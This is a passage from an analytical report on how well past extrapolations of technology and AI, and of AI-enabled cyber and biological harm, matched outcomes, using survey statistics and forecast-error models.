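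The NCSC also judged advanced attacks automated from start to finish "unlikely" before 2027, and expected skilled people to remain involved. That judgement now looks wrong. Within months, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely by itself. Booz Allen also lists the Hugging Face intrusion and attacks on several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026, which it attributes to suspected Chinese actors. Booz Allen is a contractor that urges the United States to speed up work on AI attack and defence, so it has an interest in describing the threat as urgent. But the Hugging Face intrusion alone is hard to reconcile with the NCSC's expectation.

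On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means a probability of about 25% to 35%, so events described that way should happen fairly often. The NCSC had also warned of technical surprises. It has since changed its tone, and its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells all organisations that recent models have changed the risks they face.

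The International AI Safety Report does not project a total for future harm. For 2030 it relies on the OECD's scenarios, which cover capability rather than harm. In the report, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for firm data.

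### Forecasting an AI-enabled epidemic

Rare disasters may have no past losses to extrapolate from. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025, therefore relies on structured judgement. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how the risk would change under various assumptions about AI. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory work.

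| Assumption | Median expert's risk for one year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row include protection against jailbreaks and a legal requirement that companies making synthetic DNA and similar material screen customers and orders. The experts think these safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the extra risk. A projection of biological harm based only on AI capability would leave out safeguards, which can change the estimate threefold.

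The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team on the virology test by April 2025, within months of the survey. Most of the experts had not expected AI to do so until after 2030. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, compared with about 44% for o3.

The annual risk is not necessarily 1.5% now, because advice on a written test may not help a beginner do the experiment. The nonprofit Active Site tested this with 153 novices, who had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models from mid-2025, including some with their biological safeguards removed.

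Before the results were known, the institute asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, expecting 30% and 40%.

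So AI's test scores rose faster than experts had forecast, but its practical help fell short of their forecasts. The trial tested models that are now well over a year old, and today's may help more. Forecasters who had seen the results expected 11% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2030. That implies growth of about 16% a year from the trial's 5.2%, far slower than growth on any recent measure of model capability. However, forecasters have underestimated AI before.

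Even a large gain in skill would not raise the risk in proportion. Parry and colleagues asked what a future trial would imply if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast probability of a large outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in skill roughly doubled the forecast risk. If half of the novices succeeded, the forecast was 1.3%. A person who can make a virus still has to want to cause an epidemic and succeed in starting one.

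These probabilities are very hard to check. The chance of no such epidemic in ten years would be 97% if the true annual risk were 0.3% and 86% if it were 1.5%, so a decade without one would hardly help anyone choose between the estimates. If the annual risk stayed constant from 2028 through 2040, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 4% at the lower figure and 18% at the higher one. But the experts forecast a single year, and their answers give no support for assuming that the risk stays constant.

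### Threat projections for the 2030s

Deloitte's projection and the NCSC's assessment stop at 2027, the biological study covers 2028, and Bengio and colleagues look ahead to 2030. No official body appears to have published a quantified projection of AI-enabled crime, cyber damage or deaths for any year in the 2030s.

The US National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends 2040* in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The report describes five scenarios for the world in 2040 but does not estimate how much harm AI would do in any of them.

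Estimates of the risk of human extinction extend further ahead, but they don't give a probability for each year either. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The risk could be concentrated in the 2030s or fall much later, so dividing these numbers evenly across the years would not produce a forecast for 2040.

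A figure for fraud losses in 2040 would mean little, as compounding the existing figures shows. If losses reached Deloitte's $40 billion in 2027 and kept growing 32% a year, they would be $92 billion in 2030 and about $1.5 trillion in 2040, roughly 5% of today's American economy. Starting from the $893 million that the FBI labelled as AI-related in 2025, the same growth rate gives $3.6 billion in 2030 and $57 billion in 2040. The results differ 26-fold because the starting values count different things, and neither measures how much of the loss would have happened without AI.

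## How reliable past extrapolations have been

An uncertain growth rate adds to the error from an uncertain starting value. Researchers have measured the typical size of this added error for older technologies by hindcasting, which means fitting a trend to the data available at some past date, extending it, and comparing the result with what happened.

### Trend forecasts for 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested how well six proposed laws of progress forecast the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, using 10 to 39 years of data for each. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, gave the best forecasts. Moore's law, which in its general form has cost falling by a constant percentage each year, was close behind.

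The two laws did about equally well because production of most technologies also grew exponentially. If production doubles at regular intervals, a cost that falls by a constant percentage with each doubling also falls by a constant percentage each year. The forecasts differ only when the growth rate of production changes, and Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to compare the laws properly.

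AI may soon provide a test between Wright's law and Moore's law, since most spending projections assume that growth in investment falls sharply before 2030. AI computing would then get cheaper more slowly under Wright's law, but at the same rate as before under Moore's law. Averaging the two forecasts would not help much, because *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that their errors are highly correlated.

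Nagy and colleagues also tested a law that combines the other two. It fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons also matched past data well but forecast badly.

### How the error grows with time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a simple trend forecast should be after a given number of years. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

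y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock with standard deviation σ. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the technology continues from its new level and doesn't return to the old trend line.

A forecaster who estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead has an expected squared error of roughly

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated growth rate, which compounds every year. The second term is larger when the forecast covers a longer period than the past data.

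Suppose a forecaster has data on six yearly changes and σ is 0.3. Four years ahead, the squared error is 0.09 × 6.67, or 0.6, and its square root is 0.77. Since these are logarithms, one standard deviation is a factor of e^0.77, or about 2.2. Fourteen years ahead, the same calculation gives a factor of about 7.8.

The basic formula understates the forecast error for short series. The forecaster also has to estimate σ, which multiplies the squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). Shocks tend to persist from one year to the next, and allowing for this as Farmer and Lafond do raises the squared error by another 60% to 75% in this example.

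| Error of one standard deviation, as a factor | 4 years ahead | 14 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula, 16 yearly changes | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Basic formula, 6 yearly changes | 2.2 | 7.8 |
| 6 yearly changes, both corrections | 3.6 | 33 |

About a third of outcomes should fall outside a range of one standard deviation either side of the forecast. A quantity that stands at 1 in 2026 and grows 25% a year reaches 23 in 2040. Even with the basic formula, the range around that forecast runs from about 3 to 180. That range includes both steady growth of 40% a year, which gives 111, and an S-curve that levels off below 20.

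The calculation gives an infinite expected squared error for the hyperscalers' investment boom, because the boom has produced three yearly changes and the first correction divides by zero when m is 3.

A σ of 0.3 is typical of fast-improving electronics. Farmer and Lafond estimate 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for computer memory, while most chemicals are at or below 0.1. Technologies that improve faster are less predictable. DNA sequencing fell in cost the fastest, by about 57% a year, and had the highest σ, 0.83. Training compute grows fivefold a year, faster than any technology in their data improved, so 0.3 is probably too low for it.

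### Why real errors may be larger

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on more than 6,000 hindcasts (forecasts of past years made using only earlier data) up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew the further ahead the forecast was, much as the formula implies. The test includes ordinary breaks in trend, which some of the technologies had during those years.

However, they tested only 53 of their 66 technologies. They left out the other 13, including nuclear electricity, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made that choice using the complete cost series, which nobody has when making a forecast. Someone who picks a promising technology in advance will sometimes pick one that stops improving, so real forecasts probably have larger errors than the test found.

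Most of Farmer and Lafond's data are on costs, while many AI projections concern amounts, such as dollars invested or electricity used. In exploratory work, they found that production strays from an exponential trend more than cost does. They point out that a forecast of nuclear power based on past production would have been far more optimistic in 1980 than when they wrote.

Trend forecasts can still be better than expert opinion, and their past errors have at least been measured. For several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were about a third of the actual cost.

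### Internet traffic in the 1990s

A growth rate can also be wrong from the start. A message on a mailing list for network operators quotes an April 1998 paper from the US Department of Commerce. The paper repeated an estimate by UUNET, a large internet company, that traffic doubled every 100 days, or grew nearly 13× a year. Others said it doubled every three months, or grew 16× a year.

Andrew Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T, found that traffic on the main American networks was only about doubling each year. *Internet growth* shows that the popular claim of 16-fold annual growth was impossible. Those networks carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Six years of 16-fold growth would have multiplied that by almost 17 million, which is 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, for each of 500 million users. Most people had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second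 and used them for less than an hour a day.

The claim had been true briefly in 1995 and 1996. Before and after that, traffic roughly doubled each year. A forecaster who extended the growth rate from those two years for four more would have predicted 65,000-fold growth, but traffic actually grew about 16-fold. That error is far larger than any in the table above. But growth over the whole decade was fairly steady, so a forecaster with good data for all of it would have done well.

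Internet companies rarely published their traffic, which helped the claim persist. Some also confused traffic with capacity. On a Swiss academic network's link to the United States, traffic grew 88% a year between 1996 and 2001 while capacity grew 165%, so the share of capacity in use fell. The head of the telecoms company Level 3 told financial analysts in 2000 that the supposed doubling proved fibre would remain scarce. Odlyzko thinks such claims helped inflate the bubble in telecoms shares.

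### Training compute after 2018

In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or about 11.5× a year. OpenAI was cautious about predicting whether the trend would continue, but thought it would be a mistake to be sure it would end soon.

Much of the growth in these projects' compute came from higher spending, which could not keep rising so fast for long. *On AI and Compute* cites the researcher Ryan Carey's observation that the projects' compute was growing 4 to 12 times as fast as the compute a dollar could buy.

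Three years later, *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) argued that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it. The largest runs had doubled in size about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. To stay on the trend, a developer would have needed a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

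But growth later resumed. GPT-4, released in 2023, used roughly 100 times as much compute as GPT-3. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) finds that compute doubled every 5.7 months between 2012 and 2022, or grew 4.3× a year. Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of 5.2 months since 2020.

Two unusual systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, account for some of the apparent boom and halt. They spent most of their compute generating practice games, and Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* excludes them. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, so that outlier helped set the slope.

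Training compute has therefore kept growing exponentially, though much more slowly than OpenAI's trend. Over eight years, OpenAI's rate of 11.5× a year would multiply compute by about 300 million, while 5× a year would multiply it by about 400,000. Extending OpenAI's trend to 2026 would have given a figure about 800 times too high, even with the right starting value.

### A survey of forecasts for 2025

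Forecasts of AI itself have a short record, but some of it is unusually detailed. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 participants' answers.

| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
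| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters were close on most benchmarks, but they look less accurate when judged on how much scores changed. On Cybench, they expected a gain of 27 percentage points, and models gained 47. On SWE-bench, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score to 71.7% soon after the survey opened. The median forecast implied a further gain of 16 points, but the best score rose by only 9.

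The revenue forecast was about half the true figure, for two reasons of roughly equal weight. AI Digest gave forecasters a starting value of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but by December the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster also expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the starting value supplied, but it grew about 4.8-fold from the correct one.

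Forecasters in the survey also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its own models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and it did. Many had doubted that models could give useful help to people without specialist training. The higher rating is only mild evidence that the forecasters were mistaken, because events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often. It also reflects OpenAI's own judgement of what its models can do, and in the later laboratory trial, AI helped novices less than forecasters had expected.

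AI Digest recruited these respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They still underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would worry.

Cotra came third in the survey and reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts were too high for most of the benchmarks and far too low for revenue, which she had put at about $17 billion. She notes that this is the opposite of the usual belief that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical value.

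### The pace of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how long developments took in the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*, and in reality. It reports that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the 21 months of progress predicted between publication and the start of 2027 would take about 32 months, so the scenario's takeoff, the rapid advance to superintelligence, would begin in late 2027.

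| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65% figure depends on how the group combined its results. It averaged within categories first so that compute, which supplied 7 of the 15 predictions, would not dominate. A plain average of all the predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The grade for a single prediction can also depend on which of the group's trajectories is used. METR's time horizons were moving at 1.04 times the pace of the group's central trajectory, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on its published graph, which contained an error.

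Later assessments found progress closer to the scenario's pace, which had looked a third too fast at the start of the year. By October, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, put progress at 70% to 90% of that pace, citing the group's August update. In November, the group estimated that AI's speed-up of its own development, the scenario's central claim, was slightly ahead of the scenario. That estimate covers one measure and relies heavily on METR's work at Anthropic.

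### Which forecasters came closest

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts with actual progress over about 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

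Many of the forecasts came from the LEAP panel. Most participants expected the time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and a model reached it in April. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work at the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

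Todd's own forecasts had the same fault. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, whereas after the internet spurt of 1995 and 1996 the slower trend returned. In both cases, a forecaster could not have known from early data which would happen.

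Todd calculates that the outcomes of three of his forecasts fell within his stated ranges and two did not. The panel's ranges are meant to contain the outcome half the time, so three out of five is about what a well-calibrated forecaster should expect. Both forecasts that missed were much too slow, but two cases are little evidence of a general bias. His median forecast for revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

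The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054. Anthropic's Claude and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026.

Cotra made a similar mistake as late as the start of 2026. She was about 80% sure that by the end of the year AI still wouldn't be able to write a publishable paper from scratch for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. By October, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Her forecast of a measured trend was much more accurate. She expected METR to report a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by November it had reported 27 hours.

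### Biological anchors and the wrong growth rate

The best-known long-range forecast of AI failed mainly because of one growth rate. In 2020, Cotra estimated the compute needed to train AGI by comparison with biological quantities, such as the computing power of the human brain, and then calculated when developers would have that much effective compute. Her central estimate was in the 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs to Cotra's forecast with later data. Cotra was close on how fast spending would grow and how fast computing would get cheaper, two trends that many people doubted at the time. But she assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the later estimate is 200%. Total effective compute therefore grew about 10.7× a year, compared with the 3.6× she expected.

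On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of that gap. The rest comes from smaller errors in the same direction, including the assumption that training runs would not get longer. Over five years, growth of 3.6× a year compounds to about 600-fold, and 10.7× a year to about 140,000-fold. If AGI needed a trillion times as much effective compute as the models of 2020, reaching that level would take 22 years at the lower rate and 12 at the higher one.

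Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on this input. Her main source measured how quickly programmers had reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. That paper implied improvement of about 1.7× a year, and she lowered it to 1.3× because she thought harder tasks would improve more slowly. Later research found that harder tasks improve faster, since easy tasks have fewer improvements left to make.

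*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that correcting one number can't fix the method. One of Cotra's comparisons used the total computation in animal brains throughout evolution, most of it in tiny worms. That total has no clear connection to how much compute a machine needs. On this view, averaging several guesses helps only if a sound process produced them.

That criticism is fair for the estimate of how much compute AGI needs, which nobody can check yet. Astral Codex Ten reports that a later version of the model with updated inputs gives 2030, and that this matches current opinion. That agreement doesn't show that the model is right. The projected growth rates can be checked today, and they were good for money and hardware but poor for algorithms. Cotra also treated several inputs as fixed numbers, which helps explain why she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early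 as those many forecasters now expect.

### Direction, speed and consequence

Few of these forecasts got the direction wrong. Internet traffic, training compute, benchmark scores and AI revenue all rose, as predicted. The direction was fairly easy to predict, because these quantities had been rising for years and people seldom write forecasts about trends that seem to have ended. Some predictions of a reversal have done worse, including the 2021 claim about training compute.

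The more common error has been misjudging the speed of growth. People overestimated growth in internet traffic, and in training compute after 2018. They underestimated growth in AI revenue and AI's progress in mathematics, and analysts have repeatedly raised their forecasts of capital spending. Electricity forecasts have been both too high and too low.

State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has a longer record of predictions than most forecasters. It grades 69 of its one-year predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong, and attributes the misses more to timing than to direction. For example, the 2018 edition predicted that access to Asian chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. The 2019 edition marked this wrong, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

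The consequences of AI progress are harder to forecast because they depend on how people respond. The same authors scored 75% on industry and 63% on research, counting partly correct predictions as half, but only 38% each on investment and geopolitics. Those last two categories had only four predictions each, so one more correct prediction would have raised either score by 25 points. But Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions showed the same pattern, as they were accurate on technology and mostly wrong on its social effects.

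Forecasters have done better when they expected little to change. Todd and most others correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This correct prediction is weak evidence for any theory of the economy in 2030, because people who expect rapid growth later also expected little of it by 2026.

### Which forecasts people remember

The famous cases are a biased sample because people forget the many ordinary extrapolations that were somewhat wrong. They remember Moore's law because it held for decades and von Foerster's doomsday equation because of the date it predicted. *AI 2027* and Cotra's 2020 report also attracted attention partly because AI advanced quickly after they were published. If it had stalled, fewer people would have calculated which input was wrong.

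Forecasters who publish their own grades may also differ from those who don't, and they have some freedom to choose which predictions to grade and how strictly. Lists that include every prediction are more informative. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined how well MIT's magazine *Technology Review* predicted breakthrough technologies and judged the forecasts poor. It suggests that watching for technologies already improving rapidly, as computer chips did, might work better.

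Forecasters' track records also depend on which questions they cover. Researchers usually create an AI benchmark because current models do badly on it, so scores have plenty of room to rise, and developers then work to raise them. A record made up mostly of benchmark forecasts will make people who predicted fast progress look better than a record of forecasts about, for example, robots in homes.

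### What short tests can show about 2040

A forecast can pass a one-year test and still be badly wrong about 2040. A 10% error after one year would count as a success in most of the records above, but compounded annually it grows to a factor of 3.8 after fourteen years.

Short tests also can't show whether growth will eventually level off, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. They can't rule out a later acceleration either. If automation is about to make AI research much faster, forecasts of steady growth will still have been accurate up to that point.

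The recent tests are also not independent. Reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, coding and hacking at about the same time, and the better models then helped to raise revenue. Dozens of forecasts that were too low in 2025 and 2026 may all have missed this same development, so they are far weaker evidence of a lasting bias than dozens of separate errors would be.

In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected them later. Many respondents agreed about next year's scores but disagreed about how much those scores matter. LEAP may eventually show which group is more accurate, but most of its questions about 2030 and 2040 are still open.

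Correcting forecasts for recent errors is therefore risky. Since 2025, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI, which is a reason to raise forecasts for the next year or two. But in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts more than 11 years ahead, technologies improved slightly more slowly than their trends implied. Farmer and Lafond had little data at that range, so the difference may be due to chance, but it does not support raising forecasts for 2040 too.

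One AI trend can be tested over a period nearly as long as that from now to 2040. OpenAI estimates that the compute used in AI training doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. Extending that trend to 2025 would have given growth of about 90-fold. AlexNet used about 5×10^17 operations in 2012, and Grok 4 used about 5×10^26 in 2025, a billion times as many. The extrapolation would have been too low by a factor of about ten million, even though it was based on 53 years of data, far more than exists for AI spending, AI use or time horizons.
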